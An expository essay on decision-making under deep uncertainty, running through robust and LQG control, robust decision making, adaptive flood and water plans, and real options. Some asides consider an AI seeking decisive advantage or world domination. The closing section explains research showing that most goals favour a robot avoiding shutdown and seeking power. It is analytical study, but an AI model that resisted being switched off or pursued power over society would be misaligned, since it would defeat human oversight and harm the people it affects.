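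The abstract of the version in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, Millner and Heyen (2021), states the same conclusion, that short-run predictability can matter much more than long-run predictability even if adjustment costs and long-run uncertainty are large. The American Economic Association's summary, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), applies this conclusion to local adaptation to climate change, where relatively short forecasts might be enough. It contrasts this with planting a crop, which the farmer can't change later in the season.

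### Ruin and influence

Millner and Heyen concede two important limits. One is that losses in their model depend only on how far output is from the ideal. Producing ten units too few costs the same as producing ten too many, and no state of the world is worse in itself than another. As a result, the firm acts on its average expectation and ignores how uncertain that expectation is. A real firm that would go bankrupt below a certain output could make no further corrections once that happened, so it would keep a margin of safety and pay for warning, far in advance, of anything that could use the margin up.

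The model also assumes that the firm can't affect its environment. Millner and Heyen think it fits a town adapting to climate change, which can treat the climate as given, but not the world's efforts to reduce emissions, which alter the climate being forecast. They say the lessons apply less to any large actor whose choices strongly affect the uncertainties it faces. An AI system seeking a decisive strategic advantage would be such an actor, since its rivals would respond to each step it took.

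## What happens when the controller's model is wrong?

The dive boat's planner knew exactly how hard its engine could push. Suppose instead that the engine is m times as strong as the planner thinks. The planner still orders a correction of 61.8% of the error, so each minute multiplies the error by 1 − 0.618m. The boat settles above the wreck as long as this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the policy works even if the engine is three times as strong as the planner thinks, or far weaker. Feedback often works despite a bad model, and in the 1970s control engineers wanted to know whether optimal feedback always does.

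### A regulator with no safety margin

The boat's policy is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which minimizes squared deviations plus squared control effort in a linear system whose state it can measure exactly. An LQR that acts continuously is guaranteed to keep the system stable if the actuator is at least half as strong as the model assumes, with no upper limit. Its phase margin, or tolerance for extra lag, is at least 60 degrees, compared with the 45 degrees that military specifications required of the X-29. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) relies on this guarantee in a design to suppress wing rock, an unwanted rolling oscillation of aircraft. A rival design had equally large margins in the case the paper computed, but only the LQR's are guaranteed at every flight condition. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues,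 2026) points out that the guarantee does not extend to controllers that act in discrete steps.

Real sensors are noisy and usually don't measure the whole state. A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator therefore adds a Kalman filter, which predicts the state from the model and corrects the prediction with each measurement. If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, no controller achieves a lower average quadratic penalty on state error and control effort. However, *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this regulator has no guaranteed stability margins.

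His counterexample has two state variables, and the sensor measures only the first:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w
y = x₁ + v

Here u is the control, w is a random disturbance, v is sensor noise and m is the strength of the actuator, which the regulator takes to be 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a large q means that deviations matter much more than effort. The disturbance is σ times as intense as the sensor noise. The best regulator multiplies its estimate of x₁ + x₂ by

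f = 2 + √(4 + q),

and its filter corrects each estimated variable by the latest measurement error times

d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Deviations die out only if every coefficient of the closed loop's characteristic polynomial is positive. One of those coefficients is 1 + (1 − m)·d·f, so the loop is unstable if m exceeds 1 + 1/(d·f). When q and σ are close to zero, d and f are both about 4, and an actuator 6.25% stronger than the model assumes destabilizes the loop. When q and σ are both 1,000, an excess of 0.09% is enough. With an excess of 1%, deviations double about every ten seconds (if time is in seconds). Another coefficient limits how weak the actuator can be, and that limit also approaches 1 as q and σ grow.

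The filter calculates each push's effect from the actuator's nominal strength. When the pushes are large compared with the deviations they correct, a tiny percentage error in their effect spoils the estimate, and the controller bases the next push on that estimate. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a discrete-time version that fails if the actuator is 0.07% too strong or 2% too weak.

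Doyle's result rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that LQG regulators are usually this fragile. Lee and colleagues call their own variant of the example contrived, but say that similar sensitivity appears in systems that respond strongly to control in some directions and weakly in others. In the wing-rock design, the loop could still tolerate a yaw-rate signal about 40 times too strong with an estimator of outside disturbances added. Designers can also make the filter more robust by assuming more noise than there is. Because optimality is not evidence of safety, they have to check the margins of each design.

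### A set of plants instead of one

In robust control, the engineer accounts for model error during design. The engineer describes a set of possible plants (a plant is the system being controlled) around the nominal one and looks for a controller that works for all of them.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give an example with one state variable:

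x′ = a·x + u + w.

The penalty at each step is x² + 1000u², which weights control heavily, so the best controller makes small corrections. The engineer estimates that a is 1.01, and the best controller for that value corrects 4.2% of the deviation at each step. But a is really 1.05, so each step multiplies the deviation by about 1.05 − 0.042 = 1.008, and the deviation doubles roughly every 90 steps.

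If the engineer had known that the estimate could be wrong by 0.04 either way, the set of possible plants would have run from 0.97 to 1.05. The table compares several controllers under random disturbances of variance 1.

| Share of the deviation corrected | Average cost if a = 1.01 | Average cost if a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 43.9 | no limit |
| 6% | 47.2 | 231 |
| 10.6% | 67.0 | 112 |

The controller that corrects 10.6% is the best one for a = 1.05. It works across the whole set, but if the estimate was right, its cost is 53% higher than the nominal controller's. A controller that corrects 6% barely keeps the system stable, but it adds only 7.5% to the nominal cost. At a = 1.05, its cost is twice that of the best controller.

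The small-gain condition explains which of these controllers remain stable. An error of δ in a acts like an extra push of δ·x. Under the nominal controller, a steady push of one unit moves the state by 1/(1 − 0.968), or about 31 units. With an error of 0.04, a deviation of 1 causes a further deviation of 0.04 × 31 = 1.2, so the deviation keeps growing. For the 10.6% controller, the same calculation gives 0.4, so the deviation dies away.

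The general version applies the same test at every frequency. Let W(ω) be the largest fractional error in the model at frequency ω. A controller that stabilizes the nominal plant also stabilizes every plant in the set exactly when

|W(ω)·T(ω)| < 1 at all ω,

where T is the complementary sensitivity function from the stick-balancing problem. A person with a lag of 0.2 s who balances a 10 cm weight has a T of at least 7.2 at some frequency, so the condition requires a model accurate to within 14% there. For a weight one metre up, an error of about 50% might be tolerable. A slow controller therefore needs a better model as well as a bigger stick. The designer can't simply make T small everywhere, because S + T = 1, and where T is small the controller hardly suppresses disturbances at all.

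### Playing against the worst disturbance

LQG design minimizes the average cost over random disturbances. H-infinity design, named after a mathematical measure of the largest amplification at any frequency, minimizes the damage that the worst disturbance can do. It treats control as a game against an imaginary opponent who chooses the disturbance. QuantEcon's *Robustness*, a lecture in an online collection on quantitative economics, writes the game as an equation that, for the dive boat and without discounting, becomes

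J(x) = min over u, max over w of [x² + u² − θw² + J(x + u + w)].

The planner sets the engine, u, to keep the total small, and the opponent then chooses the push, w, to make it large. The opponent pays θ for each unit of w². If θ is infinite, the opponent can't afford any push, and the planner uses the original policy. Lowering θ gives these results:

| Opponent's price θ | Share of error corrected | Average penalty, random pushes | Penalty, worst pushes |
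|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 62% | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 5 | 72% | 1.65 | 2.90 |
| Just above 2 | almost 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The penalties are per unit of squared push. A little caution, at θ = 5, raises the average penalty by only 2% and lowers the worst-case penalty by 20%. Full protection raises the average by 24%. Below θ = 2 the game has no solution, because no controller can keep the total penalty below twice the sum of the squared pushes.

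This design also protects against errors in the model, since each error acts like a disturbance that depends on the state. The more robust boat corrects deviations more forcefully, as did the more robust controllers in the earlier example, but more forceful correction doesn't always make a controller more robust. In Doyle's counterexample, putting more weight on deviations makes the regulator more forceful but reduces its stability margins.

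### From aircraft to economic policy

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent applied robust control to the problem of a central bank that knows its model of the economy is only approximately right. *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) describes economies in which both policy-makers and private decision-makers know that their models are approximations. In *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2002), the decision-maker fears that the data come from some unknown perturbation of the model and prepares for the worst such perturbation.

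In QuantEcon's *Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, the parameter θ measures how much a decision maker trusts the baseline model. An infinite θ means complete trust, and a finite θ means the decision maker suspects that some other, unspecified model is true.

In linear-quadratic problems, a decision-maker who trusts the model can first work out what to do with perfect foresight and then replace the unknown future values with forecasts. Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, show that doubt about the model changes only the forecasts. A robust version of Millner and Heyen's firm would therefore keep the same weights on present and future ideal outputs, but use forecasts slanted towards the worst case.

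The designer of a robust policy still has to decide how much to doubt the model. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, use detection error probabilities, which measure how often a statistician with the available data would pick the wrong one of two models. Suppose quarterly shocks to the economy average zero in the baseline model and 0.2 standard deviations in a rival model. With 25 years of data, a statistician who picks the model that fits better is wrong 16% of the time, so a central bank has reason to worry about the rival. If the shocks average 0.5 standard deviations in the rival, the error rate is 0.6%. If that rival were correct, the data would almost certainly have shown it already, so a policy designed to guard against it would be too cautious.

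This is better than choosing θ by taste, although the bank still has to decide what error rate is low enough to dismiss a rival model. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* describes another method, which infers the amount of doubt from asset prices. This can show how much investors fear a wrong model, but they may fear it too much or too little.

### Caution, learning and errors nobody listed

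Worst-case design depends on a realistic set of possible plants. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* warn that it is too conservative to the extent that the set contains plants that could not exist. Fujinami and colleagues' example shows how much conservatism can hurt performance. A controller designed for a = 1.8 stabilizes every plant with a between 0.3 and 1.8, but if a is really 1.01, its control cost is 37 times that of the nominal controller.

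Some sets of possible models are too wide for any fixed rule to work. Suppose a is 1.05 and nobody knows whether the actuator pushes the state up or down. A rule that corrects a share k of the deviation multiplies it by 1.05 − k in one case and 1.05 + k in the other. Whatever k is, at least one of these factors is above 1, so the deviation can grow. An adaptive controller, which revises its model as it runs, could push once, measure which way the state moved, and then choose the right rule, as long as the system survives the test push.

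Learning can also make caution unnecessary. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied controllers that treat the best estimate of the model as the truth. Once the estimate is good enough, the gap between such a controller's performance and the optimum is proportional to the square of the estimate's error, so halving the error cuts the gap to a quarter. Under the best guarantee then available for a robust controller, halving the error only halved the gap. But the controller that trusts its estimate needed a much more accurate one before it was guaranteed to be stable. The paper also shows that a controller can keep re-estimating the model while it runs, using small random inputs to help it learn, and that its total regret (the gap added up over time) then grows roughly with the square root of time. Over a run a hundred times as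 long, regret per step falls to about a tenth.

Fujinami and colleagues proved that the robust controller's extra cost also falls in proportion to the amount of data, though they suspect that it stays higher than the optimistic controller's. They also studied domain randomization, a method from robotics that minimizes the average cost over many plausible models. In 500 simulated repetitions on a system with three state variables, the robust and randomized controllers both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than the optimistic one. With more data, the randomized controller improved faster than the robust one and eventually matched the optimistic one. These results suggest using a cautious controller while data is scarce and reducing the caution as the model estimates improve.

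This works less well for fragile systems. Lee and colleagues prove a minimum gap from optimal performance for any algorithm that turns a fixed batch of data into a fixed linear controller. In their version of Doyle's example, σ sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort. If σ falls to a hundredth of its value, the algorithm needs about a thousand times as much data to achieve the same gap, because the best controller becomes so aggressive. Systems that first move the wrong way, as the rear-steered motorcycle did, can also take a very large amount of data to learn to control. These results don't cover controllers that keep learning while they run, but Lee and colleagues note that even these may, once close to optimal, generate no data about the parameters they still have wrong unless they deliberately add disturbances.

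More data does not correct an error in the form of the model. In another of Lee and colleagues' examples, the engineer sets one number in the model slightly wrong and estimates another from data. Even when the estimate becomes perfect, the loss in performance remains, and it can be arbitrarily large if the system is fragile enough. Robust control could have covered this error only if the engineer had thought to include it in the set of possible errors.

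A robust controller can work without an exact model because it is given a limit on the model's error. The controller that corrects 10.6% doesn't need to know whether a is 1.01 or 1.05, but it fails if a is above 1.106. Engineers can get such limits from repeated tests of similar hardware, and Hansen and Sargent get theirs from past data. Neither source helps much with an intervention that nobody has tried before, because two models can fit the past equally well and disagree completely about what the intervention will do. An AI system that tried to take control of a society would be in this position and have to rely on its own judgement of how wrong its model might be.

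## Can a plan be chosen to work across many futures?

Engineers often know roughly how wrong their model of an aircraft could be, so they can design a controller for the worst case within that range, but a government planning for the next eighty years seldom knows how wrong its model could be. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) call it deep uncertainty when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model is right, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes.

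Robust decision making (RDM) is a method from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Planners use it to look for a robust strategy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many possible futures, rather than the best strategy for the likeliest future. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says that computers should be used to improve decisions rather than predictions.

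### Three rules, three answers

"Reasonably well" can mean several things. Suppose a coastal town has to choose between repairing its sea wall, raising it and building a tidal barrier. The table gives the total cost of construction and flood damage over the rest of the century, in millions of pounds.

| Strategy | Sea rises a little | Sea rises moderately | Sea rises a lot | Expected cost | Highest cost | Largest regret |
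|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 10 | 60 | 200 | 44 | 200 | 80 |
| Raise | 40 | 45 | 150 | 52.5 | 150 | 30 |
| Barrier | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 110 |

If the three futures have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, repairing the wall has the lowest expected cost. Under the maximin rule, which doesn't use probabilities, the town would choose the barrier because its worst case is the least bad.

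Minimax regret, a rule that Lempert and colleagues take from the statistician Leonard Savage, picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. A strategy's regret is how much more it costs than the best strategy for the same future. If the sea rises a lot, the barrier is cheapest at 120, so repairing has a regret of 80 and raising the wall has a regret of 30. If the sea rises only a little, repairing is cheapest at 10, and the barrier has a regret of 110. Raising the wall never has a regret above 30, so the rule favours it.

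Adding a bad option can change this answer, even if the rule rejects that option. Suppose a developer proposes building houses on the seafront, which would earn the town 60 if the sea rises a little, but cost it 150 after a moderate rise and 400 after a large one. The houses have a largest regret of 280, so the rule rejects them. But the best result for a small rise is now a gain of 60, so raising the wall has a regret of 100 after a small rise. Repairing has a largest regret of only 80, so the rule now recommends it.

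Lempert and colleagues acknowledge other faults that Savage identified in the rule. It can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, for example, and group members can manipulate it by lying about the weights they give to different futures. Lempert and colleagues therefore use regret to find where strategies fail, rather than choosing a strategy solely by its largest regret.

The town could also calculate how likely a large rise would have to be to change its decision. If the chance of a moderate rise stays at 30%, raising the wall has a lower expected cost than repairing it when the chance of a large rise is above about 21%. Councillors who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above 21%.

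### Sixteen strategies that failed

Lempert and colleagues demonstrate RDM on a much bigger problem, how to keep the economy growing through the twenty-first century without ruining the environment. They use a simple simulation of a rich North and a poor South. Its most important policy variable is the decoupling rate, which is how fast pollution per unit of economic output falls each year. They score the results in four ways, because people disagree about whether to count the whole world or only the North, and whether to count the environment. The method repeats four steps:

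1. Propose some strategies.
2. Simulate each strategy in many different futures, and calculate its regret in each one.
3. Search for the conditions in which a promising strategy has high regret.
4. Use what the search finds to design a better strategy, and start again.

They began with sixteen fixed strategies, each of which speeds up decoupling by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points a year in the North and in the South. One of them, Slight Speed-Up, adds one point in both regions. It did well in nearly all of 121 combinations of economic growth and decoupling when they counted only human development in the North. When they counted the whole world and its environment, it failed badly wherever the economy grew faster than pollution per unit of output fell. A crash programme succeeded in many of those futures but wasted money in futures where the problem would largely have gone away without it.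 Each of the sixteen strategies failed on at least one of the four scores over a wide range of futures.

The next group of strategies used feedback. Under one of them, No Increase, governments adjust their policies every year so that decoupling keeps up with economic growth. This strategy looked robust until a computer search, starting from 500 random points, found a future where it failed. In that future, cleaner growth in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, and the environment could absorb nearly ten times the current pollution. No Increase therefore wrecked the Southern economy to prevent what would have been a very small environmental problem.

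Lempert and colleagues then added a Safety Valve strategy, which has the same target but relaxes it whenever the yearly cost exceeds 1% of a region's output. It had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 sampled futures. In the worst of these, pollution set off waves of epidemics in the South, and even the best available strategy did very badly.

Lempert and colleagues bring in probabilities only at the end of their analysis. In those 51 futures, a strategy that enforces looser targets whatever they cost did best on average. They calculate that Safety Valve is still the better choice unless each of the 51 is nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures, which would give the 51 a combined probability of a little under 20%. They also asked a panel of RAND experts to suggest surprises that might defeat Safety Valve. When they allowed for one of these, a sudden leap in clean technology, the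 factor of ten fell to five, or a combined probability of about 12%.

Safety Valve succeeded where the fixed strategies failed because it adjusts to actual growth and costs. Lempert and colleagues conclude that planners should look as far ahead as today's actions can influence events, even if nobody can forecast that far. They also say their model is too crude to support real policy recommendations. For example, it leaves out education, so it can't be used to test the idea that schools matter more than pollution targets.

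### Plans with a sell-by date

An adaptive plan has to specify what to watch and when to act. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to do this and applies it to water management in the Rhine delta. Planners list the possible actions and work out the adaptation tipping point of each, which is the condition under which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. A dyke might stop meeting the safety standard once the sea has risen by half a metre. The time at which it does so is called its sell-by date, and depends on how fast the sea rises. Planners estimate this date from many simulations and need only a rough range, such as 40 to 60 years.

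They then draw a map like a metro map, in which each action is a line and each tipping point is a station where the plan has to change lines. In one of Haasnoot and colleagues' examples, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and four actions could replace it. Actions A and D would work for the next hundred years in every scenario. Action B would last only about five years. Action C would last the hundred years unless one particular scenario occurs, when the planners would have to switch to one of the others. The map shows which choices are dead ends and which leave room to change course later, though keeping options open also has drawbacks.

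Signposts are measurements, such as sea level, that planners monitor to see whether the plan is still working. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which they take the next action. It has to come well before the tipping point because there is a lag before the action takes effect. Suppose a dyke is adequate until the sea has risen 50 cm, and a replacement takes 20 years to plan and build. If the sea rises by 1 cm a year, work has to start when it has risen 30 cm. If the rise then speeds up to 2 cm a year, the sea reaches 50 cm after ten years, and the land behind the dyke lacks adequate protection for the next ten. An adaptive plan therefore needs a forecast that covers the lag, though not one for the whole century.

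### The Thames and the Colorado

The best-known example is the plan for London's flood defences. Haasnoot and colleagues report that the Thames Estuary 2100 project used decision trees to plan a sequence of responses to rising seas. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the resulting plan in 2012. It scheduled repairs and higher walls but kept several options open for the end of the century, without committing London to a replacement for the Thames Barrier, which has protected the city since the early 1980s. It also provided for regular reviews of ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences.

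The agency published its first full revision in 2023. It moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050 and set 2040 as the deadline for deciding what to do about the barrier itself. A fixed plan might have left the walls too low for fifteen years. But the earlier deadline for the walls came largely from new modelling of future sea levels, so the plan still relies on forecasts decades ahead.

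The Colorado River has a longer history of planning, and it is in a much worse state. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*, the 1922 Colorado River Compact gave each half of the basin 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year. (An acre-foot covers an acre one foot deep.) Those shares relied on an estimate that the river had carried about 18 million acre-feet a year between 1906 and 1921. In most years since 2000, people have taken out more water than flowed in.

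In 2007 the federal government added guidelines with explicit triggers. As Lake Mead, one of the river's two main reservoirs, fell past set levels, Arizona and Nevada received less water. The largest cut, 500,000 acre-feet a year, was too small to stop the decline, and the states later had to agree on further cuts. A plan with signposts and triggers can therefore still fail if the actions attached to them are too weak.

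The Bureau of Reclamation, which operates the main dams, used RDM with RAND's help in a 2012 study of the river's supply and demand. To prepare for the end of the 2007 guidelines in 2026, it provided an online tool that let interested parties design operating rules and test them against many possible futures. The tool did not produce an agreement. KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026) reports that the seven states missed a federal deadline in February, and that the combined storage of Lake Mead and Lake Powell had fallen to its lowest level since May 1957, before Lake Powell existed.

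On 21 August 2026 the federal government adopted its own framework, which runs to 2036. It allows yearly releases of 5 to 12 million acre-feet from Lake Powell, and cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet for Arizona, California and Nevada. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) describes the framework as a basis for successive sets of guidelines, which the government expects to issue every two years within those limits.

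The guidelines for 2027 and 2028 cut the three states' combined supply by 1.25 million acre-feet a year. The National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) puts the reductions at 27.1% for Arizona, 16.7% for Nevada and 10% for California. On 24 August Nevada sued, alleging among other things that the government had failed to consider a reasonable range of alternatives.

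The framework is too new to judge. It allows much larger corrections than the 2007 guidelines did, but the reservoirs that once gave managers years to respond are now nearly empty. The dispute is also largely about who should bear the cuts, which simulating more streamflows can't settle.

### Do such plans do better?

There is very little evidence from real outcomes that adaptive or robust plans do better than plans based on a forecast. James Dewar, another RAND researcher, and his co-workers argued that watching a plan for many years proves little about the method behind it unless a competing plan runs in parallel. London can't run two flood-defence plans at once, and it may take decades to find out whether the present one was a good choice. Haasnoot and colleagues, who cite Dewar's argument, therefore tested their method by working through a real planning problem on paper and in simulations.

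The historical examples are weak evidence too. The Colorado Compact was a fixed plan that relied on a bad estimate, but a better estimate might have prevented much of the problem, and the adaptive guidelines of 2007 did not save the reservoirs. Lempert and colleagues mention two long-term policies that worked, the containment of the Soviet Union and the first American transcontinental railway. Neither used their method, and they say luck helped containment succeed.

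Simulations provide good evidence that a plan tested on only a few futures can be fragile. An environmental research group had published three families of scenarios for the century, including one in which society collapses. When Lempert and colleagues recreated one scenario from each family in their model, the Slight Speed-Up plan did well in all three. But it failed catastrophically in a slightly different version of the collapse scenario.

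### Who chooses the futures?

The results of RDM depend on which futures the analysts simulate. Lempert and colleagues accept this and recommend including as many different futures as possible, because leaving out an important one is a worse mistake than including one that seems implausible. Participants can later remove a future that proves impossible or add one they think is missing.

Simulating many futures helps if a future the planners missed is an unusual combination of things the model already contains, but not if the model lacks the relevant mechanism. Lempert and colleagues had to change the program to simulate their experts' surprises, and somebody had to think of the surprises first. A superintelligence could write more models and run far more simulations than RAND did, but it could not learn from the number of simulations whether any of them resembled the real future.

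Analysts can also assume probabilities without stating them. If the town leaves the large rise out of its table, minimax regret recommends repairing the wall, as if the council had given that future zero probability. Safety Valve's 51 failures out of 2,278 also depend on how the analysts sampled. They spread 5,000 points evenly over the ranges they chose for each uncertain quantity, then discarded more than half because the resulting populations seemed implausible. Wider ranges or a different test of plausibility could have changed the failure rate considerably.

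Lempert and colleagues reply that they don't treat the failure rate as a probability. They say that the final calculation weights all failing futures equally and all other futures equally, and they invite analysts to try different weights. They argue that the important question is how far the probabilities would have to change before another strategy became better. This is a good answer when the required change is large, such as a factor of ten, but if a small change would be enough, the decision still depends on the probabilities.

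Not everyone wants a robust strategy. Lempert and colleagues point out that an entrepreneur, or a leader who wants to overturn the established order, may care more about a few futures with huge gains than about doing tolerably well in most. An AI system seeking to dominate the world might reason the same way, especially if it expected to lose its chance by waiting.

### Resilience as a policy for AI

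Governments face deep uncertainty about AI because experts disagree about how it will develop and what would make it safe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risks, and that reducing uncertainty should itself be a policy goal. Resilience broadly means the ability to limit damage and recover when something goes wrong. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions take time to change how they work. They also argue that drastic measures to prevent a loss of control over superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

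This last argument about regret covers only the case where AI is normal, in which drastic measures may have high regret. If AI isn't normal, resilience may have high regret. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this second possibility by calling catastrophic misalignment (an AI pursuing harmful aims of its own) a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the question.

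A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), rejects the comparison and argues that uncertainty about AI is more like uncertainty about nuclear war, which observation is unlikely to resolve. If so, governments would gain less by waiting for better evidence. The reply also disputes the analogy with electricity, arguing that earlier technologies complemented human thought whereas AI imitates it. It concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor could be completely right about how slowly AI will spread, and that their policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons.

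That concession matters more for policy than the dispute over whether AI is normal. If AI's effects spread slowly and governments can reverse their mistakes, they can monitor what happens and tighten the rules when a trigger is reached, however unusual the technology is. Resilience would fail if AI caused irreversible harm faster than governments could respond. Evidence that businesses are slow to adopt AI doesn't rule that out.

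## What is it worth to keep options open?

A government that watches AI develop and plans to tighten its rules if things go badly holds an option, which is a right to act later without an obligation to do so. The drawback is that the government puts up with whatever harm occurs while it waits. Economists have studied when waiting is worthwhile, mostly for firms deciding whether to make an irreversible investment.

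They start from an inequality. If u(a, s) is how well action a turns out when the world is in state s, and E is the average over states, then

E[maxₐ u(a, s)] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a, s)].

The left-hand side is the average result for someone who learns the state before choosing, and the right-hand side is the best average for someone who has to choose first. Learning first can't be worse, because a person who knows the state can still do what they would have done without knowing it. It is better if what they learn might change their choice. The inequality leaves out any losses from waiting and assumes that waiting doesn't change how others behave.

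### A factory that can wait a year

*TIØ 1*, a set of lecture slides on energy finance, uses an example from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*. For $1,600, a firm can build a factory that makes one widget a year for ever at no further cost. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, a dollar a year for ever, starting next year, is worth $10 today. Building now is therefore worth

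−1,600 + 200 + 10 × 200 = 600.

Under the usual rule, which is to invest whenever the expected value exceeds the cost, the firm should build. Pindyck (2008), in *Lectures on Real Options*, uses a half-size version of the factory to show what this rule misses. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is

½ × (10 × 300 − 1,600/1.1) ≈ 773.

Waiting a year to decide whether to build is worth $173 more than building now. A firm that waited and then built regardless of the product's price would make only $545, about $55 less than if it built now. But if the price falls, a new factory would lose $500 in next year's money, and being able to avoid that loss by not building is worth $227 today. The slides also express the value of flexibility as a higher building cost. Being able to build now or next year for $1,980 is worth as much as being able to build only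 now for $1,600.

The advantage of waiting does not depend on the firm disliking risk. A firm that builds now could sell 11 widgets in advance at $200 each for delivery next year. It would lose $1,100 on the contract if the price rose and gain $1,100 if it fell, exactly offsetting the change in the factory's value. The firm would then be certain of $600, which is still $173 less than waiting is worth on average.

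The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Build now | Wait for the news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 773 |
| Price moves by $50 | 600 | 545 |
| Price moves by $150 | 600 | 1,023 |
| First widget sells for $400 | 800 | 773 |
| News takes four years | 600 | 581 |
| 30% chance that a rival takes the market first | 600 | 541 |
| Firm can resell the factory next year at full price | 827 | 773 |

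More volatility makes waiting more attractive, because the firm gains from a bigger rise and can avoid a bigger fall by not building. If the price moves by only $50, the factory is worth building whether the price rises or falls, so the firm gains nothing by waiting to find out. Waiting becomes the better choice once the price moves by more than about $65.

Waiting is less attractive when a rival might build first. If the firm would then get nothing, and building now would keep the rival out, a 22% chance of losing the market is enough to justify building now. The reason to wait also disappears if the firm could resell the factory next year for more than $1,480. It should then build now and sell the factory if the price of its product falls.

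The economist Jinhua Zhao says waiting has value when the payoff is uncertain, the investment is costly to reverse, and the investor can delay and will learn something by doing so. In his example, a project costs $84 and will pay either $5 or $15 a year forever. The project is worth $16 if the investor commits now and $30 if the investor waits a year. Waiting nearly doubles the value because the project is barely worthwhile on average, which makes avoiding the bad outcome more important.

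In a paper on antitrust, Pindyck argues that a firm that gives up the option to wait incurs a sunk cost, which is as relevant as the cost of a machine. Sunk costs can keep new firms out of a market, so uncertainty may protect the firms already there.

### The valley that nobody can restore

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a government should develop wilderness that nobody could later restore. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. All three found that a government that replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will develop too much, even if it doesn't mind risk.

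For example, suppose a dam would be worth 50 in each of the next two decades. The wild valley is worth 40 this decade, and next decade it will be worth either 0 or 90, with equal probability. Building now yields 100, waiting a decade and then building regardless yields 40 + 50 = 90, and never building yields 85 on average. A government that compares only these three options builds now. But if it will learn the valley's value before the second decade, it can wait, then build if the value is 0 and keep the valley if it is 90. This yields 40 + ½ × (50 + 90) = 110 on average.

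Arrow and Fisher called the gain from learning quasi-option value. For the valley, it is 20, the difference between the value of leaving it wild for a decade with the news and without it. For the factory, it is the $227 the firm saves by being able to refuse, before subtracting the cost of delay. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* explains that this gain is why the best time to invest under uncertainty differs even from the best time under certainty.

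The argument supports whichever choice is easier to undo, which is not always waiting. If a government puts off buying a forest and loggers clear it, the delay has led to a loss that can't be reversed.

### Do most goals favour more options?

Someone trying to predict a future AI system can average over the goals it might have, much as the firm averages over next year's possible prices. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some means, such as resources and survival, are useful for so many goals that most intelligent agents will pursue them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this for agents that make the best possible choices in a known environment with a finite number of states.

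Suppose a robot can either let people switch it off for good or stay on and settle in any of three rooms. Its goal gives a different reward to each of these four final states. There are 24 ways to rank the states by reward, and being off comes first in six of them. In the other 18, a robot that cares only about the long run stays on.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average, over a range of goals, of how well the agent can do from there:

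POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V* is the total reward from acting optimally, R(s) is the reward for the agent's current state, and γ is the weight the agent gives to rewards one step later. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of ½, the average of one draw. Being able to move freely among three rooms has a power of ¾, the average of the highest of three draws. The average of the highest draw is the left-hand side of the opening inequality, with goals in place of states of the world.

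Their theorem compares two actions. Suppose that what the agent can do after the first action includes a copy of everything it can do after the second, with the states relabelled. Then, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the first action as favour the second. They prove this by swapping the rewards of matching states, which turns every assignment that favours the second action into one that favours the first. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid a ghost in the long run, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

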